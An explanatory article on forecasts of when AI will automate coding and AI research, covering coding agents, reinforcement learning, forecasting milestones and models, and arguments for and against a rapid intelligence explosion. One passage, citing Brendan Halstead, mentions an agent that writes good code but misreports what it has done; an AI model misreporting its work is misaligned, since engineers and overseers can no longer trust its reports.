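# Forecasting the next major AI capabilities, including the automation of software development

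## What is being forecast, and what AI does in software development now

Forecasts of AI capabilities predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Many of the most closely argued ones concern when AI will write most programs, when it will run whole software projects, and when it will take over the research that companies do to build better AI. Forecasters focus on software partly because language models, the systems behind chatbots, have improved at it so quickly. AI companies also consist largely of people who write and run software, so a system that did their work could help build its own successor faster. Forecasters' dates differ by years and sometimes by decades, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the same phrase, such as "automating coding", for quite different events.

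### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, edits code, runs it and reacts to the result. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Suppose customers complain that the export button in a web application has stopped working, and an engineer passes the complaint to an agent. The model alone can only produce text, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working directory and the engineer's request. If the model responds with a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final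 message with no tool request.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives a typical order of steps, which might go like this for the export button. The model runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether parts of the application work correctly, and one test fails. The model searches for files that mention the function named in the error, reads them, and finds that somebody recently renamed a data column that the export function still looks up under the old name. It edits the line and runs the tests again. If they pass, it reports the change. If they fail, the new error goes into the prompt and the model tries again.

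Depending on the settings, either the engineer approves each edit and command, or a second AI system reviews them and blocks the risky ones. The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from the start of the session. This is one reason long tasks cause problems that short ones don't.

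The engineer checks the work at the end and merges it into the shared codebase. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to give the agent measurable checks so that it can verify its own work more easily. It is easy to test whether an export works, but hard to test whether customers find the export page confusing.

### Training on tasks that a program can mark

Measurable checks matter even more in training. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and code. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks where a program can mark the result right or wrong, such as writing formal proofs or code that has tests.

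A developer might take a codebase with a known bug and tests that fail until someone fixes it. The model makes, for example, sixteen separate attempts. A program runs the tests and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, each attempt is weighted by its reward minus that average, so a pass gets +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug. But if all sixteen attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need large numbers of tasks near the limit of what the model can already do.

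Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, attribute a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training. They also call current abilities "jagged" because leading systems solve some very hard problems but fail at some simple ones. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that benchmark progress sped up around 2024 because companies began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. He expected the effect to fade as this training came to use most of the available computing power. He also thought it plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and longer tasks, could automate nearly all AI research. Much of the dispute among forecasters is about that last possibility, which depends on how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries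 over to work that no program can mark.

### Code, engineering and the job

Writing code means turning a decision about what software should do into a program. Software engineering also includes finding out what users need, designing the system, reviewing changes, operating the result and maintaining it for years. For the export button, someone had to decide which data customers may export and in what format. Someone also has to make sure that changes don't expose one customer's records to another, and respond when the export server fails at night. An engineer's job is broader still, and includes negotiating deadlines, training colleagues and answering for failures. Whether a company keeps that job depends on how much software it wants as well as on what the tools can do.

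Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression among its own staff. Newcomers get specific instructions, such as to fix an export button. More experienced staff get goals, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its Claude models can now work out how to solve an underspecified problem, but still have large gaps in their ability to choose which goals to pursue.

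Evidence from ordinary firms suggests that coding can improve faster than the rest of software development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose with both simple assistants and agents, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

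### The milestones, in order

Forecasts give dates for events of very different difficulty. "AI writes most code" and "AI finishes assigned tasks" have no standard definitions, so the table gives a plain reading of each. The other three milestones, and a working test for each, come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Definition | Working test |
|---|---|---|
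| AI writes most code | More than half of the code that a company merges comes from a model | Company counts or developers' estimates |
| AI finishes assigned tasks | An agent takes a task that a person has set through to an acceptable result, under supervision | Success rates on benchmarks or in real use |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Without its human coders, a present-day AI project would go as fast as with human coders and no AI, using 5% of its computing power for the AI coders |
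| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research and development, making all human researchers obsolete | The AI qualifies as an AC and, on 1% of the computing power, matches the research judgement of a human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the project's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

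The AC test compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company could pass it and still get more done by keeping both, so a forecast date for AC does not predict when the profession will end. The test also concerns an AI company, not a bank or a hospital. The working test refers to coders, while AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC by a company's willingness to lay off its "software engineers", which is a larger claim for anyone who distinguishes coding from engineering.

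The difference between AC and SAR is research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *AI 2027*, an older forecast, used a stricter coding milestone than AC. Its "superhuman coder" had to match what a project could do if all its coders were as good as its best one and worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how far apart the milestones can be within one company. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it published a second measure, of AI research and development as a whole, on a 0-to-5 scale that the research group Epoch AI had proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request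 while a person supervises and approves. At level 5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, collaborated on more than 90% and did none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

AI was writing most of Anthropic's code that summer, but it was not doing the company's research by itself. Neither figure shows whether the company had reached AC, because that depends on what would happen if the engineers left. The 26% also rests on Claude's own ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels.

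Even a claim about code alone can be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, then added that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that such teams were a minority and that the company average was closer to 50%. It also estimated that AI probably made engineers less than twice as fast, rather than the ten times a 90% share might suggest, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort.

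### Benchmarks and capabilities indexes

Outside the companies, most evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task in SWE-bench, a standard software benchmark, consists of a real open-source codebase and bug report. A solution counts if it fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that models went from scores in the low single digits to near-perfect ones in two years. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that tests meant to stay hard for years now become saturated in months.

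A capabilities index avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model that assigns each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the model to all the results together puts systems on one scale even when they took different tests, provided the tests overlap. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. However, the points on such a scale have no natural meaning, and no score on it corresponds to AC. An index also misses any ability that none of its benchmarks test, which could include running a service for a year.

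### How people make the forecasts

The simplest method is to extend a trend. The most cited trend, from the testing organisation METR, is the growth of the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project instead extended AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion, on the order of the whole world economy, at the end of 2031. The group concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Epoch AI worries that forecasters extend whatever is easy to measure, and nobody has had a direct measure of how close AI is to doing AI research.

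Other forecasters model what drives the trend. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links growth in computing power to the automation of tasks, and automation to investment and economic growth. The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend and then allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for each doubling of task length becoming easier than the one before. Such models make their assumptions visible, but the assumptions can still be wrong. The AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. When they replaced their earlier model with this one, their forecast for full coding automation became three to five years later, more because of changes in the modelling than because of new evidence.

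Surveys and forecasting markets collect expert judgement, which can include considerations that no equation covers, but the results are very sensitive to wording. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. In practice, forecasters combine methods. For example, Eli Lifland, an author of the AI Futures Model, added about a year and a half to the model's median date to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

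### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. At the companies that build them, AI now writes most new code. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has put Claude's share at "90%-plus". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. The account from OpenAI comes from a single pseudonymous researcher, who told followers in January that AI wrote all of their code, according to Fortune (2026).

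Elsewhere the share is lower. In a survey by DX, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of merged code in the first quarter of 2026. The use of agents has since grown enormously, at least in public projects. Amplifying (2026), a small tracking service, counts pull requests (proposed code changes) that carry an agent's marker. Its weekly count for Claude Code rose from 18,800 in December 2025 to 1.9 million in the last full week of November 2026. Markers are an imperfect measure, and a proposed change is not necessarily useful, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold rise.

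Early in the year, forecasters began to predict earlier dates. In January Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, a much stronger claim than that AI would write the code. By spring the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in task length, the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code, which had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In the autumn, AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems led some forecasters who had expected slower progress to shorten their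 timelines as well.

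## The view that AI will automate coding and then AI research within about two years

In November 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development by much. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

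Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about a different milestone, "powerful AI." *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January, he thought it might be one to two years away, though possibly much further. In June, he called it likely in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are observed patterns in how models improve as developers add computing power and training data.

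Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, has been more cautious about dates. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she estimated a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of TED-AI by then. Her work is relevant here mainly for its evidence on how quickly AI is improving at software.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

The best-known statement of the view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, with numbers that readers could check later. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow, then discarded the draft and started again. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

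Daniel Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that four years later, that scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. OpenAI hired him, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

Many readers took the year in AI 2027's title for its authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided. AI can't arrive before the present but could take decades, so 2027 can be the most likely year even if most of the probability lies after it. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, the scenario's coding milestone, was 2030.

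Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also use their scenario to make forecasts. They measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and extend its remaining timeline accordingly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they first estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, then revised the estimate to about 75% in July.

### From longer tasks to automated coding

The argument starts with AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can finish. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* (AI Productivity) summarises Cotra's figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 212 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but roughly every 3.5 months by early 2026. The longest horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in ten weeks. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that her January software forecasts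 already felt "much too conservative".

The forecast depends heavily on which of those rates continues. If task length starts at 12 hours and doubles every 212 days, it would reach about 130 hours after two years, a little over three working weeks. Doubling every 3.5 months would bring it to about 1,400 hours, or some eight months of full-time work. This step therefore assumes that something close to the recent, faster rate will last. Amodei expects that because of the record of the scaling laws. He notes that commentators have repeatedly announced that AI was "hitting a wall" while measured abilities rose smoothly for a decade, though he grants that the trend is not certain to continue.

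Being able to complete long tasks is not enough to make an AI an Automated Coder (AC). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which models completed very large programming jobs with only moderately sophisticated supporting software, but the results of these jobs were easy and inexpensive to check. Predicting AC from these demonstrations requires assuming that no important kind of coding will stay permanently out of AI's reach.

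This assumption is explicit in the AI Futures Model, where the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, so AI can do all coding tasks at some finite level of capability. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, humans would always do some important tasks better, which its developers consider unrealistic.

Amodei described the same stretch as a series of milestones in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. First, a model writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next, it does 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that. By the time of the interview, some of his staff had reached the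 second milestone, with AI writing all their code. Fortune quoted the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying he had submitted 22 code changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Amodei expected AI to do end-to-end coding within one or two years.

Patel objected that people become valuable by learning on the job for months, which models can't do. Amodei replied that a codebase contains much of what a new engineer has to learn, and a model can read it into its context window. A million tokens, the word fragments that models process, would take a person days or weeks to read. He added that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude isn't familiar with the code. This is a good answer for programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is written down. Amodei was less sure about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing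 a novel. He thought models' skill was already carrying over to such work, but might not carry over completely.

### From automated coding to faster progress

One reader of the newsletter Interconnects, who thinks this outcome is likely, summarized the next part of the argument in a comment. Once AI can do all the coding, people working without its help might need about five more years to build AI that can do all AI research, but with its help they should need much less time. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this step takes months.

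This view depends on research judgement either improving soon after coding does or mattering little enough that fast coding makes up for it. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with verifiable answers. Halstead took this as a reason to expect AC sooner too, since human-level coding would probably not lag far behind human-level judgement. But the restriction to verifiable answers matters, because researchers often have to choose a direction long before anyone can tell whether it was good.

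The last step is from automated research to TED-AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI, and so quickly ends up with something that can do every kind of intellectual work. This requires that better software can keep producing better AI even though chips, electricity and the duration of experiments don't improve as fast.

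Amodei's figures show how such a feedback loop could begin unnoticed. In February he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work overall by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel had asked why, if these tools were so useful, the company with the best coding model didn't pull steadily ahead of the others. Amodei answered that a 5% speed-up is too small to notice among the other things that affect a company's progress, but that 20% or 40% would start to matter.

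He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to do take up the other 60%. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the project takes 62% of its former time, an overall speed-up of only 1.6x. An AC on its own would therefore not cause an explosion in research. For this view to be right, AI must also take over the other parts, one after another.

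By September, Amodei believed this was happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. Only three months earlier, Anthropic had published an outline of its own history in which the stage where agents build and train new models was dated "20XX?".

### How to compute a date

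The AI Futures Project's model has many parts, but in August the project published a version with three inputs that is simple enough to calculate by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it the best simple model for predicting AC. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 2x means they do the same work in half the time, and 1x means AI doesn't help.

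The model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Call present uplift U, the uplift at which AC arrives U*, and the doubling time d. The wait is then

d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for present coding uplift, 20x for the uplift at AC, and 5 months for the doubling time of uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, AC would arrive in May 2028.

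The table gives the results for other inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4x | 3.6 months | 20x | 10 months | June 2027 |

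The threshold for AC matters least. The full AI Futures Model has a median threshold of 32x, while Kokotajlo used 20x because companies can use AI for coding less efficiently than they use people, which the model leaves out. Using 32x instead adds less than four months. By contrast, raising the present uplift from 1.2x to 4x brings AC almost 20 months closer, even with the same doubling time. People who disagree only about whether AI is a modest or a large help to engineers today should therefore differ by more than a year and a half on when AC will arrive.

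The wait for AC is also proportional to the doubling time. Each additional month of doubling time delays AC by 4.2 months when starting from 2x, and by 6.6 months when starting from 1.2x, because more doublings remain from the lower starting point.

The 1.2x figure is the top of the range that METR found in a study of developers, and the 4x figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo settled on 2x partly because METR thought its own numbers were too low and employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

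The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If staff overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor in every survey, the estimate of present uplift is too high but the doubling time is still correct. The doubling time would be too short only if the exaggeration grew. Kokotajlo still chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

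The full model, which also lets the doubling time shrink as AC approaches, gives somewhat earlier dates than this arithmetic.

### The time horizon, revenue and uplift anchors

In the full model, progress is growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. The main unknown is how much effective compute AC requires. The model uses three methods to estimate that amount, called anchors.

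Originally, forecasters guessed the length of task an AC would have to complete reliably, then extended METR's time-horizon trend to that length. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, says this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. The predicted date also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon will need less additional effective compute than the one before, and forecasters disagree about this.

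The second anchor is revenue. The authors relate the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. They extend that relationship and guess how much such a company would be earning when it reached AC. In a discussion of the April update, one of the AI Futures Project's authors suggested that a possible sign would be AI coding revenue being about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

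Revenue also depends on more than capability, including profit margins and the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers. The authors therefore assumed growth of 5–7x a year rather than the 10x Anthropic had recorded. Amodei gave another reason for caution when he told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow powerful AI within one or two years, or conceivably five, because large companies take time to approve and install new tools. If so, revenue could be a late sign of AC.

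By August the authors gave the most weight to uplift. It measures coding ability more directly than revenue does, and they feel more certain about its value at AC than about the values of the other two anchors. They also expect uplift minus 1 to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon, so the forecast depends less on guesses about how the trend will bend. The disadvantage is that uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, which makes its current value less certain.

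Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for AC, and became slightly more confident as a result. The model calculated the dates, but they are not independent, because he guessed the inputs for all three with the same overall picture of AI in mind. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple model before choosing his own values.

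### Four forecasts in a year

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | A new model replaced the one behind *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | The uplift and revenue anchors, and *AI 2027*'s pace |
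| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

The AI Futures Project based its April revision on new evidence, after changing its model in December. It switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, which showed faster growth, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an AC would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

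That second adjustment changed the date based on a judgement about a single model, without any new measurement of what AC requires. This illustrates why the authors wanted an anchor with a clearer endpoint.

The August revision was small. The new anchors supported fairly similar dates, and Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward by one month because of the finding that the world was moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead published a forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029 for AC. The authors also made the model predict slower progress after AC, because they realised that a company must retrain its AI models before it can benefit from a better training method.

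Then, within three months, the forecast changed more than at any other time that year. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, said that anything from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7x estimate also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although Lifland and colleagues had recently thought it was behind.

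A 1.7x increase in the rate of progress requires much more than a 1.7x increase in staff productivity, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run. So the 1.7x figure can't be compared directly with the 2x coding uplift in the August calculation.

The authors then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
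| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the least secure method. This method simulates many futures with different settings and keeps only those with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 met this condition, so the date is the median of a small and unusual group. If the model rarely produced the speed-up because its structure is flawed, the remaining runs have the same flaw. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May moved the predicted date later, because acceleration would then have been building more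 gradually.

The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem, and most of them still point to 2027 without assuming that AI will speed up its own development any further. But they cover a short and exceptional period, and both the METR estimate and the figures on automated research concern one company. The forecasters say METR's report influenced their change of mind more than anything else. If the true rate were at the lower end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be below 1.3x and much of the case for such a large revision would disappear.

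The revision was large. In August Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. SAR is the harder milestone, so his expected date for AC must have moved at least two years earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that people who needed METR to confirm it should have changed their forecasts sooner. He also worried that some were now overreacting.

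### Room for error, and the condition on the forecast

The forecasts have wide ranges around their medians. In August Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project says the late end is so distant because growth in computing power and research staff is likely to slow, so if AC doesn't come soon, each further step towards it will take longer.

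Lifland again added time for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, when his median was 2030, and by August he thought his later date looked more accurate. He made a smaller correction to the new model because the team had tested it more thoroughly. He worries about data because the model assumes it improves at the same pace as methods, which might not hold where AI-generated examples are a poor substitute for real ones.

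Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident. It gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. He suspected that progress might come to depend on whether AI systems reason soundly and do what their users intend, since an engineer gains little from an agent that writes excellent code but misreports what it has done. He thought these qualities could improve more slowly than technical skill.

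Some corrections go the other way. Lifland expects the transition from AC to TED-AI to be faster than the model indicates, because AI would also help to design and manufacture chips. Halstead allowed for this too, but in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months for the transition, in case real research has delays that an idealised model leaves out. The November update says that it was published quickly because the topic is urgent, and that modelling errors are possible but very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

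None of these forecasts allows for a deliberate slowdown. Until August the authors had been unclear about this, and some had made different assumptions from others. They then agreed to predict what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. In November they called for an industry-wide pause, so they hope development will be slower than their forecasts assume.

The forecast's assumption that AI development won't be deliberately slowed has already begun to fail in a minor way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has also voluntarily committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing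 to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that 14 days is so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Delays of a few weeks would hardly affect a forecast for the whole of 2027, but with a compulsory wait of up to three months for each new generation of models, SAR could arrive in 2028 without showing that the forecast had been wrong.

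## The view that abilities beyond coding depend on things current methods lack

Forecasters who expect a longer wait for TED-AI often accept that AI will soon take over coding, and some accept that it will take over AI research too. They doubt that top expertise in every other field would follow within months. Two people can therefore agree completely about what coding agents do today and still differ by a decade on when TED-AI will arrive.

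### Erdil's one-in-five chance

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to help run Epoch AI, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself gave 10–20% over the next three years, and his median for full automation is 2040.

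Erdil's main reason is doubt about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently to improve AI, the improved AI does the same, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too thin to make it likely. AI companies have kept adding chips for as long as AI has helped with their research, so nobody has seen the loop run on a fixed stock.

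A 20% chance before 2029 can be reconciled with a median of 2040 if there are two possible routes. Either the loop takes off within a few years, or progress keeps depending on new chips, new data and slow experiments. On this reading, the fast route accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points before 2040, and the slow route accounts for the other 30. The forecasts fit together only roughly, because full automation presumably includes physical work, which makes it a harder milestone than expert-level AI.

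Erdil has changed his forecast dates considerably. An interview that Patel published in April 2025 opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", where AGI means AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Erdil now expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

Kokotajlo replied that present limits, such as models' need for far more examples than a person needs, will "melt away" once AI has automated research. That may be right, but it assumes a strong feedback loop from automated research. If the loop fades early, some of those limits could remain.

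### How strong the loop would have to be

The technical name for the loop is recursive self-improvement. Staff at METR (2026) warn that people define the term very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. Under a loose definition, AI that helps engineers write training code already qualifies. The dispute is about whether the gains lead to further gains.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

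A simplified calculation shows the effect of such a shortfall. Suppose AI improves by 10%, which speeds up research enough to produce a further gain r times as large, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain is 10% / (1 − r), so an r of 0.5 turns the original 10% into 20%. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is only about 11–12.5%.

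*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Research also has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress will therefore take exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

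METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, published six weeks later, weakened that last point, though the writer Karthik Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to extra computing power for experiments. Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required increasing research spending. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

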